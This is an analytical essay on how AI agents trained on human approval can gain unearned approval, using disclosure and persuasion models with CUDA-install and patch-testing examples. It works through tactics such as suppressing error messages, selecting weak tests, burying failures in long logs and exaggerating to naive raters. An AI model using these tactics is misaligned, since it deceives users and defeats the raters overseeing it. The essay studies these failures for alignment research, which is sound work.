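A rater can learn about an agent by looking at several of its logs together. In the ten-agent example, one successful installation and one silent log from the same agent are enough to expose suppression, because an agent that stops never installs CUDA, and an agent with normal logging never leaves a silent log after trying to install it.

An equilibrium rater has kept learning in this way until their belief about the agent's policy matches the policy that training has settled on. In equilibrium, no other policy would score higher under that belief. Unlike the policy-aware rater above, the equilibrium rater judges any departure from the expected policy as if the agent were still following that policy.

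That difference rules out the best policy in the NumPy example. If the agent always tries the installation with default logging, an equilibrium rater correctly takes a quiet log to mean success. Skipping the installation would then seem to be worth 6, compared with 3 for trying it, so the agent would do better by abandoning the policy that made the rater's inference correct.

Even a rater who always knows the current policy can have this problem, because of how reinforcement learning normally works. It varies the agent's behaviour from run to run and reinforces the runs that score well. Suppose the agent tries the installation in a share $x$ of its runs and skips it in the rest, and that the rater always knows $x$. The agent's true value is $1+2x$, and its apparent value is the same, so both rise at a rate of 2 as $x$ increases. When the agent always tries, so that $x=1$, this rate breaks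 down as

$$2=-3+5.$$

The −3 is the score for trying minus the score for skipping, with the rater's belief held fixed. The +5 comes from the change in belief, since more attempts make a quiet log better evidence of success and raise the score of every quiet run. A training method that compares runs under the rater's current belief includes only the −3, so it moves the agent towards skipping. This calculation uses the paper's numbers but isn't in the paper. So the equality of apparent and true value protects the user only if training compares whole policies and the rater knows each policy when scoring it.

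As the agent tries less often, a quiet log becomes weaker evidence of success. Once the agent tries in fewer than about 46% of its runs, the rater values a quiet log at less than 2.5, and verbose logging scores higher. In the only equilibrium, the agent always uses verbose logging, and the rater would give a quiet log less than a 30% chance of being a success. The user gets 2.5 instead of 3.

In this equilibrium, the rater values verbose logging at exactly what it is worth, so the loss comes from overjustification rather than deception. For the agent, an equilibrium belief works like any other fixed belief, so the theorem still applies, as do the examples where no fixed belief leads to the best policy.

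The loss can be much larger. When the CUDA installation succeeds one time in ten, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers. But if the rater comes to expect this, a log that doesn't mention CUDA seems harmless, so attempting the installation with errors suppressed seems to be worth 2, compared with 1 for stopping. The only equilibrium is to attempt the installation with normal logging, which leaves the user with −2.5 instead of 1.

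With even odds of success, normal logging is both the best policy in the CUDA example and an equilibrium, as long as the rater's suspicion of a silent log is at least 5/6. The rater can't learn this suspicion by watching the agent, because an agent that always uses normal logging never leaves a silent log after installing the drivers. It has to come from reasoning about why an agent would deviate from its usual policy.

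### When scepticism forces disclosure

Milgrom showed how such reasoning can force someone to reveal what they know. In his model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more the buyer purchases. He may withhold data or describe them vaguely, but he can't report anything false. If a product scores 7 on some test, he may report "7" or "at least 5", or say nothing. The buyer knows what the salesman wants and decides how to interpret each report.

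Suppose products are worth 1, 2 or 3, with equal probability, and each salesman has data that prove his product's value. If every salesman stayed silent, buyers would value each product at 2, so a salesman with a product worth 3 would show his data. Silence would then indicate an average value of 1.5, so a salesman with a product worth 2 would show his data too. This process, which economists call unravelling, leaves only salesmen with the worst product silent, and a buyer who sees no data concludes that the product is worth 1.

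Milgrom proves more generally that in every equilibrium of this game the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Whatever the data are, the salesman could report them exactly, so the report he does make must lead the buyer to expect at least as much quality as the exact data would. If it ever led the buyer to expect more, the buyer's estimates would be too high on average. By the law of iterated expectations, that can't happen to a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy, so every report leaves the buyer with the estimate that the full data would have given.

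Milgrom requires the buyer's interpretation to match the salesman's strategy only for reports the salesman actually makes. For any other report, the buyer may draw any conclusion consistent with it. But in equilibrium the buyer always adopts the least favourable interpretation, and this extreme scepticism keeps the salesman from hiding anything. Such scepticism would play the same role as the 5/6 suspicion in the CUDA example.

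The result depends on several conditions that raters of AI systems may not be able to count on:

- The salesman can't lie. An agent that writes its own log might be able to.
- The buyer can tell when something is missing. Milgrom's model in effect lets the buyer check the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves open what happens when the buyer can't tell how much data the salesman has.
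- Disclosure costs nothing.
- The buyer can take in everything the salesman reports.

Each installation example breaks one of these conditions. An agent that stopped after the drivers has no log entry to prove that it didn't try CUDA, so a sceptical rater punishes it for lacking evidence it could never have supplied. In the NumPy example, the agent can prove its success and scepticism forces it to do so, but the user loses a point each time and would rather avoid that loss.

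Milgrom also analysed a buyer who can take in only $k$ of the salesman's $N$ observations. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. A rater with time to read only ten lines of a thousand-line log is in much the same position. The agent can still choose the ten best lines, but a rater who reasons like the buyer won't mistake them for a typical sample.

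A sender may withhold even good news if the reader has private information about the sender. Harbaugh and To (2005) showed that the weakest sender with good news gains most from announcing it, so an announcement can make the sender look bad. They tested this by looking at when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabi. A rater who already has other evidence that an agent is good might likewise treat a log full of proof as a sign of weakness.

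Whether real people are as sceptical as Milgrom's buyer is a question for experiments.

### What a rater must know to be calibrated

Emmons and colleagues set out what a person needs to know to form calibrated beliefs about what an AI assistant has done, meaning beliefs that match the real frequencies.

Proposition 2.2 covers an assistant whose policy doesn't change. A person who knows the policy, how the environment works and how it produces observations can work out the probability of any state of the world from what they have seen so far. Proposition 2.3 covers an assistant that changes its policy after each round. A person who knows the environment, the assistant's initial policy and its update rule can predict each later policy and interpret the observations accordingly.

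Under a weaker requirement noted in the paper, the person needs only a calibrated prior over the assistant's policy, since Bayes' rule will then give calibrated beliefs. That condition is still demanding. The fixed-prior rater's expectation that two agents in ten suppress errors might be exactly right for the agents that exist before training and badly wrong for the one that training selects. To stay calibrated, the rater needs a prior over the agents that training will produce, which depend partly on the rater's own verdicts.

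For a large language model, the knowledge that Proposition 2.3 requires is partly available. The developers have the initial weights and wrote the update rule, so they could in principle compute the policy at every step, as training does. But someone who has the weights still doesn't know how often the model hides a failure by leaving it out of the log. The propositions assume that the rater can draw every conclusion that follows from what they know, which no human can do.

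The propositions give sufficient conditions, but a rater can often manage with less knowledge. In the CUDA example, a rater needs only the share of silent logs that hide a failure, and developers could estimate it by checking a sample of runs in full. Lang and colleagues suggest a related approach, mixing a few resource-intensive evaluations based on full observations with many less demanding ones based on partial observations. The estimate would go out of date as the agent learned, so the checks would have to continue throughout training.

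Both propositions hold even when the assistant interferes with what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the person more information. One observation is more informative than another if the second could be produced from the first without knowing the true state. For example, a normal installation log is more informative than a suppressed one because deleting the error message turns the first into the second, and the message can't be recovered from the suppressed log. Adding `2>/dev/null` meets the strict definition only when the user doesn't mind hidden failures in themselves ($r=0$), because a positive $r$ changes the reward as well.

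The paper uses "interference" rather than "deception" because a rater who knows the policy becomes less certain when the assistant withholds information, but their beliefs remain calibrated. Lang and colleagues use "deception" for raters who may not know the policy and whose beliefs can therefore be wrong on average. The same command can count as either, depending on what the rater knows about the policy.

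### A calibrated judge who convicts too often

Calibration doesn't stop an agent from winning more approval than its work deserves. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor always wants a conviction. He chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but he must report the outcome honestly, and the judge knows exactly what he chose.

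The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts the guilty 30% of defendants if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge knows that an incriminated defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so she convicts 60% of defendants.

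The judge makes no error of reasoning. When she thinks guilt is 50% likely, half of those defendants are guilty. But she reaches the right verdict 70% of the time, as often as if she had acquitted everyone without seeing any evidence, so the investigation helps only the prosecutor.

Suppose a coding agent writes correct patches 30% of the time, and a policy-aware rater approves a patch if it is at least as likely to be right as wrong. The agent chooses which tests to run. If it picks tests that all correct patches and three in seven incorrect patches pass, half of the passing patches are correct, so the rater approves them. The agent wins approval for 60% of its patches while reporting every test result accurately. An agent that wrote correct patches 59% of the time and ran tests that caught every mistake would win approval for only 59%.

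This doesn't contradict the proof that apparent value equals true value for a policy-aware rater. The proof concerns the average of the rater's estimates, which Bayes' rule fixes. A yes-or-no verdict depends on how many estimates reach the threshold, and therefore also on their spread around that average, which Bayes' rule doesn't fix. The equality carries over to training only if the reward increases linearly with the return the rater expects.

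The table shows the coding agent's average reward under five rules for turning the rater's belief into a reward. An approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0.

| Reward for each patch | No tests | Weak tests | Perfect tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability that it is correct | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Approval if at least 50% likely to be correct | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Approval if at least 90% likely to be correct | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
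| The probability squared | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| The square root of the probability | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow explain the pattern by the shape of the sender's reward as a function of the receiver's belief. The sender does best to reveal everything if the curve bends upwards, as the square does, and nothing if it bends downwards, as the square root does. A threshold reward is flat on both sides of a jump, and the sender gains by grouping cases so that, in as many as possible, the receiver's belief is just high enough to say yes. Boltzmann-rational approval is a smoothed version of this jump.

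Raising the threshold helps, though the agent can adapt to it. Under the 90% rule, the agent does best with tests that pass every correct patch and one incorrect patch for every nine correct ones. It then gets approval for a third of its patches, only slightly more than with perfect tests. But the rater has to reject a patch that they think is 80% likely to be right, which is hard to do if they need one.

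The prosecutor has an advantage over Milgrom's salesman because he commits to an investigation before he knows its result. He then reports whatever it finds, so the judge has no omission to hold against him. The salesman already has the data when he decides what to show, and a sceptical buyer can punish him for keeping something back. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication would gain the sender more, so 60% is also the ceiling for the coding agent, provided the rater knows its policy and approves at even odds.

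A trained agent is in some ways more like the prosecutor than the salesman, because training has already fixed how often it runs weak tests by the time a rater sees a log. If weak tests led to more approvals during training, the agent will run them more often.

The squared score in the table would remove that advantage, but it would reward gambling when work can be partly successful. A patch that is certain to do half the job would get 0.25, while one with an even chance of doing all of it or none would average 0.5.

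## Theory of raters who take observations at face value

In Milgrom's model, the buyer distrusts a salesman's silence because he considers why the salesman would leave something out. A naive rater ignores this question and assumes that a run had no errors if its log shows no error messages. The harm this does depends mostly on what training rewards.

### Observing naively and acting naively

Emmons and colleagues formally define a person as observing naively if their behaviour is a best response to some assistant that never interferes with observations. This definition is slightly broader than the phrase "at face value" suggests, because a best response only has to be optimal for observations that the imagined assistant would produce. Someone who believes the assistant always tries CUDA with normal logging would expect never to see a silent log, so they could react to one in any way, even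 with suspicion, and still count as observing naively.

The definition of acting naively covers only choices that can't change the state of the world. In those choices, the person picks the option with the best immediate reward. A rater comparing two finished runs is in much the same position, since the verdict can't change either run.

### Assistants that share the user's goals

In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, an assistant works on a remote machine where logging is off. It can try to install CUDA with logging off or switch logging on first, and the installation succeeds half the time. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, the user runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average.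 The assistant shares this payoff, so its best policy is to switch logging on.

Theorem 4.2 of the paper generalizes the example to any assistant without private information, meaning one whose observations the person could work out from their own. In every such game, at least one optimal pair of policies has an assistant that never interferes and a person who observes naively. The proof starts from an optimal pair that involves interference and gives the person the fuller observation instead. The person can ignore the extra detail and act as before, so the pair does no worse. Naive observation is harmless here because the assistant does not interfere, as the person assumes.

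When the assistant knows something the user doesn't, naivety can be useful even though the user's belief is false. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Only some of them work with the user's other software, and the assistant knows which. It can't tell the user, but it can remove versions from the list, and its best policy is to remove all the incompatible ones. If six versions are available and two are compatible, a user picking at random succeeds one time in three with the full list and every time with the filtered list.

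A naive user wrongly believes that the list shows every available version, while a user who knew the assistant's policy would correctly infer that it shows the compatible ones, but both install a version that works. Emmons and colleagues use this example to show that in some games every optimal pair of policies involves interference, so a blanket rule against withholding information would leave the user worse off. The assistant doesn't need to filter the list if it can tell the user which versions are compatible, though this result assumes that messages take no effort to read and that the user understands them.

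Naive action can give even a well-meaning assistant a reason to show something false. In another example from the paper, a user chooses between two machines for a computing job, both built for ordinary processors, and cares only slightly which one they get. The assistant will later choose between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics cards, and it doesn't know which of those the user strongly prefers. It can't learn this from a choice between two ordinary machines, so it does best to disguise one of them as a graphics machine and see which the user picks. The user could instead have used the pick as a code, choosing the first machine to mean "I prefer graphics cards", but few people would. If the user and the assistant can talk freely, neither the code nor the disguise is necessary.

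### The same reading when training rewards approval

In all these examples the assistant receives the user's real payoff, so if it misleads the user into a bad decision, it loses as much as the user does. Approval training removes this link between the assistant's payoff and the user's.

Suppose we change only the assistant's reward in the experiment on the remote machine, so that the assistant gets a point whenever the user decides to go ahead. Suppose also that it can delete failure messages, and that the user reads a log without one as a success. With honest logs, the user goes ahead half the time, and the assistant averages 0.5 points. If the assistant deletes the failure messages, the user goes ahead every time. The assistant's average rises to 1, while the user's falls from 0.5 to −0.5.

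The user reads logs the same way as before, and that reading was correct for the assistant that shared the user's goals. Naivety is therefore hard to judge from a rater's behaviour alone, because a habit that works well with one assistant can be harmful with another whose logs look the same.

### Inferring too little from other people's choices

Most people are neither fully naive nor fully strategic, and economists have built models of the ground between. Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, assume that people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how far those actions depend on what the others know. The name comes from the winner's curse. A number $\chi$ between 0 and 1 measures the mistake. After seeing another player's action $a$, a person's belief about that player's private information $t$ is

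$$P_\chi(t\mid a)=(1-\chi)\,P(t\mid a)+\chi\,P(t).$$

At $\chi=0$ the person updates by Bayes' rule, and at $\chi=1$ they learn nothing from the action and keep their prior.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car on sale for $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. Only the owner of a lemon would sell at that price, so a Bayesian buyer refuses. A cursed buyer thinks that a car on offer has a $\chi/2$ chance of being good, and so values it at $1,500\chi$ dollars. This buyer therefore buys if $\chi$ is above two thirds, and always gets a lemon.

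Cursedness also makes unravelling incomplete. In Eyster and Rabin's revelation game, a politician has a flaw whose size is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and can reveal it truthfully or stay silent. The politician wants voters to think the flaw is small. Fully Bayesian voters assume the worst about a silent politician, so every politician reveals. Cursed voters don't assume the worst, so in equilibrium a politician reveals only a flaw smaller than $1/(1+\chi)$.

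| $\chi$ | Politicians who stay silent | Voters' estimate of a silent politician's flaw | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | one third | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 1 | half | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The same reasoning applies to an agent that can leave its faults out of a log. The agent records its small faults and omits its large ones, so the rater underestimates the large ones. In the laboratory data that Eyster and Rabin reanalysed, a moderate $\chi$ nearly always fitted better than $\chi=0$.

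A cursed rater isn't always easier to exploit than a Bayesian one. Suppose good and bad agents are equally common, and either can attach a proof of quality to its work. A good agent loses 4 points by producing the proof and a bad one loses 6, and the agent's reward is ten times the rater's belief that it is good. If a fully Bayesian rater took the proof as a sure sign of quality, the proof would raise the reward by 10 points. Bad agents would then produce it too, so it couldn't separate them from good ones. A rater with $\chi=0.5$ has a belief of 75% when it sees the proof and 25% when it doesn't, so the proof raises the reward by 5 points and only good agents gain by producing it. At $\chi=0.8$ the proof raises the reward by only 2 points, so neither type produces it. With these numbers, the proof separates good agents from bad ones only when $\chi$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, so a rater who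 infers somewhat too little can end up better informed than a Bayesian rater.

A fully cursed rater ignores the link between an agent's actions and its information, which is different from taking its reports literally. If half of an agent's runs fail and it labels every run a success, the label carries no information. A fully cursed rater infers nothing from it and correctly puts the chance of success at one half, whereas a rater who took the label literally would be certain of success. Eyster and Rabin prove that ignoring the link between actions and information is no mistake when everyone acts the same way whatever they know.

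Their definition formally requires that a player's options don't depend on what the player knows. The revelation game violates this, since a politician can't truthfully report somebody else's flaw. The definition also treats a game as a single round of choices. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the idea to games with several stages.

### Receivers who believe what they are told

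*Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) studies receivers who take messages literally. A sender, such as a financial analyst, knows the true value $x$ of something and sends a message about it. Receivers want to act on $x$, but the sender wants them to act as if the value were $x+b$, where $b$ is the sender's bias. A share $q$ of the receivers is naive and believes the message. The rest are strategic and understand how the sender exaggerates.

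If the sender cares about the average response, the equilibrium message is

$$m=x+\frac{b}{q}.$$

Strategic receivers subtract the exaggeration and act on $x$. Naive receivers act on $m$. The average response is $q(x+b/q)+(1-q)x=x+b$, exactly what the sender wanted.

Suppose a share is worth 10 and the analyst wants the market to value it at 12. If half the investors are naive, the analyst reports 14. If only a quarter are, the analyst reports 18, and if a tenth are, 30. The average valuation is 12 in each case. Educating some of the naive investors therefore doesn't reduce the analyst's influence on the market, and it makes the remaining naive investors more wrong.

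The strategic investors do surprisingly well. In the standard model of cheap talk, where every receiver is strategic and messages don't directly affect payoffs, the sender can't credibly report the exact value, so some information is always lost. Naive investors discourage exaggeration, because too large a report would push the average past the sender's target. This keeps the sender's reports consistent enough for strategic investors to decode them.

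Kartik and colleagues also consider a single receiver who is naive with some probability. The sender can no longer balance one person's overly strong response against another's weaker one, because each possible response counts separately. The sender still inflates the message but doesn't reach the ideal outcome, because a naive receiver responds more strongly than the sender would like and a strategic receiver responds less strongly.

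Two assumptions matter when applying this model to trained agents. The first is that the scale has no upper limit, so the sender can always exaggerate as much as the equilibrium requires. If values have a maximum, an equilibrium of this kind reveals the truth only up to some point below that maximum. The second is that the sender has a target and loses by overshooting it. An agent trained to get the highest possible score has no such target, so it gains nothing by holding back with naive raters, and only the end of the scale or the risk of a check would limit its exaggeration.

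### Persuading biased receivers with honest evidence

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example can choose what to investigate but must report the result honestly. De Clippel and Zhang (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, ask what happens when the judge makes mistakes in updating. They describe many such mistakes with a distortion function, which takes the belief that Bayes' rule would give and returns the belief that the person actually forms. A simple version is

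$$\text{belief}=\chi\,\nu^*+(1-\chi)\,\nu,$$

where $\nu$ is the correct belief, $\nu^*$ is the belief towards which the person leans, and $\chi$ is the strength of the pull. The sender's problem then has the same form as with a Bayesian receiver. The sender works out the reward from each correct belief, allowing for the distortion, and chooses the investigation whose mix of correct beliefs gives the highest average reward.

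If $\nu^*$ is the prior, the receiver is conservative and updates too little on evidence. The formula is the same as Eyster and Rabin's, but here the effect usually hurts the sender. Suppose again that 30% of defendants are guilty and that the judge convicts when she believes guilt is at least 50% likely.

| $\chi$ | Correct probability of guilt needed for a conviction | Highest conviction rate | Correct verdicts |
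|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 43% | 87% |
| 5/7 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.8 | no evidence is enough | 0% | 70% |

Insensitivity helps an agent that has something to hide, because the rater infers too little from the agent's silence, but it hurts an agent that needs evidence to persuade the rater. Up to a point, it also improves the judge's verdicts, because the prosecutor needs better evidence to convince her.

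Other biases favour the prosecutor. If the judge leans towards guilt, so that $\nu^*$ is certainty of guilt, the prosecutor can convict everyone with an investigation that reveals nothing, provided $\chi$ is at least 2/7. A code rater this biased would approve any code that came with a test report, whatever the tests were. A judge who neglects base rates is also easier to persuade. If she gives the 30% prior half its proper weight, measured in log-odds, the prosecutor can convict 76% of defendants.

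De Clippel and Zhang note that a gullible receiver, who adopts whatever belief the sender suggests, is best for the sender, and a stubborn receiver, who never updates, is worst. They prove that between these extremes, for any two different updating rules in a large class that includes Bayes' rule, neither is better for the sender in every situation.

In one of their examples, a conservative manager is easier to influence than a Bayesian one. An employee, Abe, gathers evidence about a venture that has an even chance of success. If the manager puts Abe in charge, he gains 1 from a success and loses 2 from a failure. But if she becomes more than 80% confident that the venture will succeed, she gives the job to Bob. With a Bayesian manager, Abe can't let favourable evidence justify more than 80% confidence, and he earns 0.25 on average. A slightly conservative manager, with $\chi=0.1$, is 80%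 confident when the evidence justifies 83%. Abe can then use more accurate evidence without losing the job, and his average rises to 0.30.

A bias can also protect the receiver. De Clippel and Zhang consider a firm that chooses what to tell a customer about how well a product suits her. The firm does best to group good matches with some poor ones, so that a Bayesian customer is just willing to buy, and she buys too often. A customer who is biased against the product needs stronger evidence, so the firm has to leave more of the poor matches out of the group. At the right strength of bias, she buys exactly when she should, but if the bias is too strong, she never buys.

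Counting the same evidence more than once is especially harmful. Suppose 30% of an agent's patches are correct, and the agent runs a weak test that every correct patch and five in six incorrect ones pass. A pass should raise a rater's confidence only from 30% to 34%. If the agent reports the pass in five different formats and the rater treats them as five independent tests, confidence rises to 52%. A rater who approves patches at 50% confidence or higher would then accept 88% of them. De Clippel and Zhang cite a result by Levy and co-authors that, with enough pieces of evidence, a sender facing such a receiver can get close to its best possible outcome.

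Their own model allows only one round of evidence. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) and Azrieli and Das's *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) allow more. Azrieli and Das show that a sender gains from spreading evidence over time in many settings with non-Bayesian receivers, but never with a Bayesian one. The example of the judge with $\chi=0.8$ suggests why. Conclusive proof of guilt raises her belief only from 30% to 44%. If she then starts from 44%, a second conclusive proof raises her belief to 55%, and she convicts.

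### How much credulity makes hiding errors pay

A similar weighting shows how little a rater must take at face value for an agent to profit from suppressing CUDA errors. Suppose the agent always suppresses them, and the rater gives weight $\chi$ to the face-value reading of a silent log, $p_H=0$, and weight $1-\chi$ to the policy-aware reading, $p_H=1$. The rater's overall suspicion is then $p_H=1-\chi$. This has the form of de Clippel and Zhang's rule, applied only to silent logs, where $\nu^*$ is certainty that no failure is hidden. Cursedness instead pulls beliefs towards the prior.

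Hiding errors pays when suspicion is below Lang and colleagues' threshold of $5/(5+r)$, which here means

$$\chi>\frac{r}{5+r}.$$

With $r=1$, the rater only has to give the face-value reading more than one sixth of the weight.

### Pools of raters

Suppose now that a share $q$ of raters is naive and the rest are policy-aware, and that developers average their scores. The average score for a silent log is

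$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)(-4-r)=1-(1-q)(5+r),$$

which is also the score that a single rater with $\chi=q$ would give, so the threshold is the same. With $r=1$, hiding errors pays if more than one rater in six is naive. The other five could all see through it and still be outweighed, because each of them values a silent log only 1 point below an open failure, while the naive rater values it 5 points above.

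In Kartik and colleagues' model, any naive share, however small, lets the sender reach the desired average, because the sender can exaggerate as much as necessary. A silent log misleads each naive rater by a fixed 6 points, so it fails when few enough raters in the pool are naive. An agent that writes its own summary can make stronger claims when fewer raters believe them.

Developers who collect pairwise comparisons pool raters' choices instead of averaging their scores, and the reward model fits the overall share of raters who prefer one log to the other. A naive rater scores a silent log 5 higher than an open failure, so under Boltzmann-rational choice the rater prefers the silent log with probability $\sigma(5\beta)$. For a policy-aware rater the probability is $\sigma(-r\beta)$. Training favours hiding errors when the average of these probabilities over the pool is above one half. The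 table gives the share of naive raters at which that happens.

| Dislike of hidden failures | Averaged scores | Comparisons, β = 0.1 | Comparisons, β = 1 | Comparisons, very large β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=1$ | 17% | 17% | 32% | 50% |
| $r=5$ | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $r=20$ | 80% | 76% | 50% | 50% |

When β is small, choice probabilities change almost in proportion to the difference in scores, so a strong opinion counts for more than a mild one, as it does in an average. When β is large, each rater in effect casts one vote, however strong their opinion. Voting makes the pool harder to exploit at $r=1$, where the policy-aware raters object only mildly, and easier at $r=20$, where they object strongly. For a single rater with a mixed belief, β would not change the threshold.

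The outcome also depends on which logs developers ask raters to compare. Suppose that, with $r=1$ and β = 1, raters compare silent logs and open failures only with successful installations, never with each other. Raters almost never prefer either log to a success, but naive raters make that mistake much more often with a silent log than with an open failure. With unlimited data, the reward model would score the silent log above the open failure if as few as five raters in a thousand were naive. Detecting the difference would take a very large dataset, since even a naive rater prefers a silent log to a success only about once in 22,000 comparisons.

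## Theory of Boltzmann-rational raters: what choice noise changes and what can be inferred through it

In a pool of naive and policy-aware raters, the inverse temperature β affects how many naive raters are needed before hiding errors benefits the agent. For a single rater with a fixed belief, β often does not affect which policy training selects. It does when the amount of noise depends on what the agent did, and when the learning algorithm is designed to correct for the rater's limited view.

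### When the noise cancels out

Suppose a rater chooses with inverse temperature $\beta$ and the learning program assumes $\hat\beta$. The program converts the frequency of each choice into log-odds and divides by $\hat\beta$, so it infers

$$\text{inferred gap}=\frac{\beta}{\hat\beta}\times\text{gap in apparent return}.$$

If the program has the right value, it recovers the apparent returns exactly, up to a constant. If it uses the same wrong value for every comparison, it scales every gap between returns by the same factor, so the same policy still ranks highest. The fixed-prior rater from the ten-agent example values a silent log at −0.2 and a logged failure at −4. Training rewards that agent for hiding the failure whether the program infers a gap of 3.8 points or 1.9.

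The scale of the learned reward does matter when it competes with another term, such as the penalty that developers of language models usually add for drifting too far from the starting model. If raters are noisier than the program assumes, the learned differences in reward all shrink and the penalty counts for more. The model then improves less, but training also pushes it less toward inflating its performance.

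These results assume unlimited comparisons. With a finite number, some noise is useful, because a rater who never errs reveals which log seems better but not by how much. For example, a successful CUDA installation and a logged failure are 15 points apart. The table shows roughly how many comparisons of the two a program that knows β would need in order to estimate that gap with a standard error of 10%. The figures come from the textbook formula for the precision of an estimated frequency.

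| β | Rater picks the success | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54% of the time | 18,000 |
| 0.16 | 92% of the time | 230 |
| 1 | all but once in 3.3 million | 1.5 million |

A perfectly reliable rater would reveal only that success is better than stopping and stopping is better than failure. Scores of 2, 1 and −4 fit that order as well as the true values of 11, 1 and −4 do, but an agent using them would attempt the installation only if it succeeds more than five times in six, when the true threshold is one in three. To decide whether to hide a failed installation, the agent needs to know only whether the silent log scores higher than the error message, which a perfectly reliable rater reveals at once.

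### When bad work is hard to read

Real raters are unlikely to be equally reliable on every log. A person comparing two ten-line logs will probably choose more consistently than one comparing two logs of a thousand lines. Lang et al. and Emmons et al. keep β constant, but we can work out from their choice formula what happens if β varies.

A failed CUDA installation is worth 5 points less than stopping after the drivers. If the log shows the failure plainly and β is 1, the rater prefers stopping 99.3% of the time, and the program correctly infers a gap of −5. If the agent instead buries the error in a very long log, and this lowers β to 0.2, the rater prefers stopping only 73% of the time. A program that still uses β = 1 then infers a gap of −1, so it gives the failure a score of 0 instead of −4.

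An agent that shows successes plainly and hides failures would then average $11p$ in learned reward, where $p$ is the chance of success. Training would favour attempting the installation whenever $p$ is above one in eleven. At $p=0.2$, for example, an attempt has a true average reward of −1 and stopping has a reward of 1, but the attempt averages 2.2 in learned reward.

This can happen even if the rater has no false beliefs. The rater may understand that the long log records a failure, know exactly how bad it is, and still choose less consistently. Knowing the agent's policy therefore doesn't prevent this. A policy-aware rater's apparent value equals the true value, but the learning program infers a different value from the rater's choices.

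Obscurity shrinks favourable gaps too, so it helps only work that is worse than what the rater compares it with. If raters compare the buried failure with a successful installation, a gap of −15 shrinks to −3 and the failure scores 8. The learned score then depends on which comparisons the developers collect.

The program could in principle use a lower β for long logs. But choices depend only on the product of β and the gap, so a 73% preference fits a gap of 5 at β = 0.2 as well as a gap of 1 at β = 1. Lang and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Mindermann and Armstrong that learning both how a person chooses and what they value from their choices requires further assumptions. Developers could supply one by planting comparisons that show raters the same failure in a short log and a long one, each against the same alternative. Any difference in the inferred scores would then come from the presentation.

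Noise also fails to cancel when one course of behaviour can leave different logs and the program learns only the average of the choice frequencies. Suppose a logging fault deletes the error message from half of all failed installations, and a naive rater compares failed runs with runs that stopped after the drivers. With the message, the failed run seems 5 points worse. Without it, the two logs are identical and the rater picks at random. On average the failed run seems 2.5 points worse, but the program infers a smaller gap:

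| β | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.46 |
| 1 | −1.08 |
| 10 | −0.11 |

Here a more reliable rater leads the program to infer a smaller penalty for failure. However strongly the rater condemns visible failures, a failed run still wins at least a quarter of its comparisons, because the rater chooses at random when the failure is hidden. If the program believes the rater is almost never wrong, it interprets a 25% win rate as a very slight preference against failure.

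### Why a helpful assistant might withhold detail

Emmons and colleagues show that choice noise can give even an assistant that shares the user's goals a reason to withhold information. In their Example 6.2, a user must run a terminal command with one of two flags. One flag is worth 0 and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability, and each flag is equally likely to be the better one. The assistant can show the user the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which says only which flag is better.

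With the summary, the user always expects the better flag to be worth 4. At β = 1 they choose it with probability $\sigma(4)$, about 98%, and average 3.93. With the manual, they hardly ever make a mistake when the better flag is worth 7, but when it is worth 1 they choose the wrong one 27% of the time. Their average is

$$\tfrac12\cdot 7\,\sigma(7)+\tfrac12\cdot 1\,\sigma(1)\approx 3.86.$$

So the assistant does better by showing the summary, even though the manual contains everything in the summary and more.

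Emmons and colleagues explain the example by saying that the manual is more complicated and easier to misread. But their formal model doesn't include this difficulty, since β is the same for both documents. In the model, the user makes more mistakes with the manual only because it sometimes reveals that little is at stake. That would make sense for someone who puts less effort into small decisions, but it is odd for someone who has just read which flag is better, because learning that it is better by only 1 point doesn't make it any harder to type.

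Proposition 6.3 of the paper extends the result to every β above zero. For each β, there is a game in which neither side has private information and the assistant's best policy always withholds some information. The proof rescales the values in the example, so that flags worth 0.1 and 0.7 at β = 10 produce the same choices as flags worth 1 and 7 at β = 1. The proposition does not show how common such games are.

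With the payoffs fixed at 1 and 7, the manual is better than the summary when β is below about 0.77 and worse when β is above that. The noisier user therefore benefits from more detail, which Emmons and colleagues call counterintuitive. When choices are close to random, the gain from revealing a 7-point gap is larger than the loss from revealing a 1-point gap. They prove that for small enough β, extra information never hurts in a single decision. They also argue that for large β, information hurts if it never changes which option is best. (The inequality for this result is reversed in the printed Proposition E.2 but correct in the proof.) If the information can change which option is best, a sufficiently reliable user does better with it.

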